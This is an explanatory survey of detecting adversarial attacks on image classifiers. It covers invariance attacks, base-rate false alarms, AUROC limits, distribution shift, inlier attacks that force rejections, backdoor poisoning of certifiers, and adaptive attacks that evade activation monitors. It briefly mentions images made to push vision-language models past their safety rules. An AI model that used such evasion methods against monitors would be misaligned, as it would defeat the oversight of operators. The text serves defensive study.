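An invariance attack changes what an image shows without changing the classifier's label, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. For example, an attacker might redraw a 3 as an 8 that the classifier still labels "3".

In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards, so that a complete set of outputs determines the image. Some outputs were the logits, and the rest had no effect on the label. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first. A monitor that reads only the logits must give the resulting image and the first image the same score, so it cannot flag only one of them.

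Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make this worse. If an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 are a distance D apart, a classifier that labels everything within D of the 3 as a 3 will get the 8 wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Jacobsen and other researchers changed MNIST images enough that people saw a different digit, but so little that robust classifiers kept their answers, in some cases provably.

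These images fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example because their true label changes. They still matter for monitoring because the classifier can be wrong while its output stays steady. A monitor that disturbs the image and checks whether the label changes would not flag them. One that reads the pixels or early activations might flag an odd-looking digit, but a cleanly drawn 8 isn't odd, even when the classifier labels it a 3. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to recognise 8s better than the classifier does.

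### What would settle the dispute

In a fair test of whether every successful perturbation leaves a trace, the attacker would first make a large set of images that fool the classifier and are meant to look normal at every layer. The defender would then train the best possible detector on half of them, alongside clean images, and test it on the other half. If the detector did no better than guessing, however much data and computation it had, the claim that every attack leaves a usable trace would be hard to maintain. Sabour and colleagues came closest to making such a set, with images that imitate other images' activations, but they matched only one layer at a time.

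Even if defenders detected every attack, each attack might leave a different trace, which would help a defender who has samples of the attack but not necessarily one who has seen only normal images. Detection without a rule requires a detector that is fitted to clean images, fixed in advance, and still able to catch whatever a fully informed attacker sends. By Tramèr's theorem, a very good detector of this kind would also imply a classifier that is robust at half the perturbation budget, so convincing evidence of such a detector will probably have to come with progress on robust classifiers.

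Two easier experiments would also help. One is to run the same detectors on Nakkiran's images and on PGD images that fool the same classifier, to see whether bugs are easier to detect than features. The other is to repeat EleutherAI's test on several robust classifiers, counting only the attacks that succeed. If the AUROC stayed at chance, failed attacks could no longer explain the result, and adversarial training would seem to remove the trace that an activation monitor relies on.

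## False alarms and attacks the detector has never seen

A detector that catches attacks in a benchmark may be of little use in deployment, even if every attack leaves a trace. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of attacked and normal images, and take the normal ones from the same dataset the detector learned from. In deployment, attacks are rare, normal images change with the weather and the camera, and the next attack may be one nobody has published.

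### Why nearly every alarm can be false

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. On average, it catches 9.5 attacks. It also flags 1 percent of the normal images, or about 10,000, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is an attack.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

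odds that an alarm is real = (attacks / normal images) × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

Here the first factor is about 1/100,000 and the second is 95. Catching every attack would only raise the second factor to 100, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 950. The table shows what happens at other false positive rates if the detector still catches 95 percent of attacks:

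| False positive rate | False alarms per million images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate must be about 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. The table makes the detector look better than it would be, because a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

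Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer network break-ins. Axelsson considered a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If there were 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

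These rates were assumptions, and nobody knows how common attacks on image classifiers are. If 1 image in 100 were an attack, about half of the alarms from the detector in the first example would be correct. The operator's task is therefore easier when an attacker sends thousands of similar queries, but it is very hard if the attacker submits only a single finished image.

It is also hard to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.03 percent, or 300 false alarms per million images.

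### What AUROC leaves out

Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99 but produce very different false alarm rates in use. Suppose the first scores 99 percent of attacks above every normal image and the other 1 percent below every normal image. It can catch 99 percent of attacks with no false alarms. Suppose the second scores 1 percent of normal images, perhaps the blurred ones, above every attack and the rest below every attack. It cannot catch any attack without also flagging at least 1 percent of normal images.

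Most detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. If the scores of normal and attacked images form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but only 16 percent at a false positive rate of 0.001 percent. At the lower rate, if a million images include 10 attacks, the detector would catch one or two of them and raise about ten false alarms.

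The true positive rate at a low, stated false positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had an AUROC of 0.715 against informed L2 attacks on photographs of house numbers, clearly better than guessing. But at a false positive rate of 5 percent, it caught only 2.4 percent of the attacks, about half as many as flagging 5 percent of images at random would have caught.

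Precision, the share of flagged images that are attacks, also depends on how common attacks are. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports precision on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, with a target false positive rate of 2 percent. At that rate, a detector that caught 95 percent of attacks would have a precision of 98 percent on the test set. If 10 in a million images were attacks, the same detector's precision would be about 0.05 percent.

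### Ordinary changes that set off alarms

The false positive rate, treated so far as fixed, rises in practice when new images look different from the normal images the operator used to set the threshold. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, familiar objects look different, as in fog or through a new camera. In a semantic shift, the objects themselves are new. For a monitor meant to catch attacks, an alarm about either is a false alarm if nobody is attacking the system.

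Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared how detectors respond to new kinds of object and to covariate shift, in which familiar objects look different. They collected 31,807 photographs of 637 kinds of object missing from ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They drew these from the same larger collection as the usual photographs, so that little besides the objects would differ. One of their sets for covariate shift was ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as drawings. When images from the two sets were about equally far from ordinary ImageNet photographs, as measured by a separate network, newer detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new objects.

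Very simple changes to an image can have a large effect on a detector's score. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier's prediction stayed the same. But the scores two detectors gave the photograph moved 38 and 40 percent towards the anomalous end when ranked against the scores of the photographs of new objects.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 detectors on telling familiar classes from new ones. They then added altered pictures of familiar objects to the normal images, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. On ImageNet, this lowered the AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 percent when the new classes were similar to the familiar ones. For the simplest detector, which uses the highest class probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Training the classifier on more varied pictures raised another detector's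 AUROC in the test with altered pictures from 0.612 to 0.697.

Rare but legitimate objects are a different problem, because these detectors are supposed to flag them. The best detector in the same study separated ImageNet photographs from clearly different pictures with an AUROC of 0.957. That would be useful to an operator collecting examples of new objects, but an operator looking for attacks would also get alarms for unusual plants, with nothing to show that the images were harmless.

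Detectors built for adversarial images have similar trouble. *Feature-Filter* (2021) tested one on ImageNet pictures with three kinds of random noise, using only pictures that kept the same predicted label after the noise was added. By the stricter of two measures, the detector wrongly flagged 19 to 26 percent of them, depending on the noise and the settings. If 1 picture in 100 were this noisy, the noisy pictures in a set of a million would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

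A newer detector seems to do better. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, and concludes that harmless corruption does not trigger the detector. However, if half the test images were attacks, its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3 percent. That is good for a benchmark, but it would mean about 30,000 false alarms per million harmless noisy images. The result also may not hold for fog, snow or motion blur.

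### Setting off alarms on purpose

An attacker can exploit this sensitivity to force rejections, as in the earlier speed limit sign example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) call this an inlier attack in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*.

Against a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence, the attack works much like PGD, with a different goal. Instead of a wrong label, it seeks a small change δ that makes the class probabilities as equal as possible:

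minimise L(F(x + δ), U), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Here F(x + δ) is the list of probabilities, U gives every class the same probability, and L measures how far apart the two are. Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for its three classes. If the attack changes them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the label is still correct, but the detector rejects the sign because the confidence is too low. Chen and colleagues found that several standard detectors failed badly against attacks that used a budget of 1/255 and only ten steps, although the attacker needed the model's parameters.

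*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) measured the effect of altering only the legitimate images. The detector in this test scored how evenly the classifier spread its probabilities across the classes. The attack reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.799 to 0.369 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.899 to 0.474 on CIFAR-10, where the detector tended to rate the altered legitimate images as slightly more suspicious than images of unfamiliar things.

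Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the classifier on altered versions of both normal and unfamiliar images. They also argue that ordinary adversarial images should count as normal, because a small change does not alter what an image shows. By that definition, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag adversarial images, so training a detector to resist false alarms could make it worse at catching attacks.

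An attacker can cause false alarms even in a detector that never accepts a wrong label. A certified defence can abstain whenever it fails to prove that an image's label is safe, and an attacker can make the proof fail. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, did this by planting a hidden trigger during training. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. Such an attack requires access to the training data or the model's supply chain, whereas an inlier attack changes only the image.

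False alarms can also make a real attack easier. Axelsson notes that security specialists have long regarded the daytime as the best time to get past an electronic alarm, because the staff are used to false alarms then. Someone who knows nothing about gradients could send a monitor hundreds of blurred photographs, which could get the operator used to false alarms or persuade them to raise the threshold.

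### What a rejection costs

Rejecting flagged images pays off when

(cost of accepting an attack) / (cost of rejecting a normal image) > (false alarms) / (real alarms).

If a detector raises 1,000 false alarms for every real one, it is worth using only if accepting an attack does more than 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a normal image. A face recognition system that controls a door can meet this condition, because an employee who is turned away can try again, while an intruder who is let in could do great harm. Miller and colleagues describe access control as a case where wrongly letting someone in matters much more than wrongly keeping someone out.

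False alarms are much harder to handle in a car because it has to keep acting. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, a false positive rate of 1 percent means a false alarm about every three seconds. At 0.001 percent, it would be about one an hour. In practice, false alarms would come in bursts because successive pictures look alike, and a burst is harder to ignore than a single bad frame. Each time, the car must fall back on something such as its other sensors, a stored map or the driver, and braking for no reason is itself dangerous.

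In a clinic, a doctor usually checks the flagged scans. Suppose the clinic takes 500 scans a day, with the same attack rate and detector as in the first example. The doctor would check five false alarms a day, which is manageable. But an attack would arrive only about once every 200 days, after about 1,000 false alarms, and by then the doctor may have stopped looking for one. A new scanner could also make the detector suddenly flag most scans.

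Lorenz and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a choice between integrity and availability. A fallback that is as good as the classifier and always available would make the classifier unnecessary. Real fallbacks are slower, more expensive or less accurate.

### Attacks left out of training and attacks aimed at the detector

Researchers often use "unseen" both for attacks left out of a detector's training and for attacks built to evade that detector, but the two test different things. An attack left out of training may still produce images much like those in training, whereas an attacker targeting the detector searches for images that it scores as normal.

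Three recent methods learn from attacked images, so they are not anomaly detectors. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small classifiers on 51 measurements of the image itself, such as the strength of fine detail and the directions of edges. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an activation-based detector to a new classifier. The same researchers' verifier, described earlier, uses signature-guided training, in which the training attacks imitate activation patterns typical of each class.

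| Method | Attack used in training | Held-out attack | Result on the training attack | Result on the held-out attack | Attacker knew of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens (small neural network) | Carlini and Wagner's | DAmageNet | 99.5% accuracy | 86.2% accuracy | No |
| GraphRectify | PGD, 10 steps | FGSM and two longer L-infinity attacks | AUROC 0.874 (PGD, 20 steps) | AUROC 0.836 to 0.912 | Yes |
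| Signature-guided verifier (CIFAR-10) | PGD, L-infinity | L-infinity attack built on AutoAttack | AUROC 0.791 | AUROC 0.792 | Yes |
| Signature-guided verifier (CIFAR-10) | PGD, L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner's, L2 | AUROC 0.791 | AUROC 0.645 | Yes |

The FeatureLens row shows its largest drop. DAmageNet is a published set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. With XGBoost, a different type of small classifier, accuracy averaged 95.2 percent when the training and test attacks differed, compared with at least 99.5 percent when they matched.

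In the worst case, the AUROC was still 0.992, but accuracy was only 86.2 percent. The detector ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from one attack was wrong for the other. Setting the threshold on clean images might recover part of the lost accuracy if the errors were missed attacks and not false alarms.

Yang and colleagues also tested FeatureLens on images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety rules. It classified 86.8 percent correctly with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 98.2 percent with no limit. However, they split these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have been trained on this attack.

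The paper gives a mathematical argument that a simple rule can separate attacked images from clean ones, but the argument builds a different rule for each pair of images, which is possible for any two different points. It does not show that one rule works for all images, and it does not rule out an attack that keeps the 51 measurements nearly unchanged.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify against attackers who tried to fool both the classifier and the detector. Their held-out attacks were similar to the training attack, since all of them followed gradients within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The biggest change at test time was the classifier. Without adaptation, the detector had an AUROC of 0.299 on a new classifier, far worse than guessing. After adaptation, it averaged 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. An operator who updates the classifier therefore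 needs new attack examples and more training to keep the detector working.

The average of 0.877 may be too favourable. FGSM evaded the detector better than a 100-step attack, which suggests that the longer attack was weak. Each attack also gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, but a determined attacker would try other weights. At a fixed threshold, the detector classified only 70.8 percent of images correctly.

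At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the verifier caught 21.5 percent of the held-out L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. If a million images included 10 such attacks, it would catch about two and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It caught 1.4 percent of the L2 attacks, little more than the 1 percent that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate. Leaving out the signatures raised the AUROC against PGD from 0.791 to 0.832.

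An anomaly detector isn't trained on any attacks, so catching a published attack doesn't test whether it can be evaded. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this for a simple version of Mahalanobis distance by attacking it directly on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.006, and every attack got through. Two detectors based on the classifier's outputs did almost as badly, with AUROCs of 0.019 and 0.027. The verifier's AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010 without its training against informed attackers.
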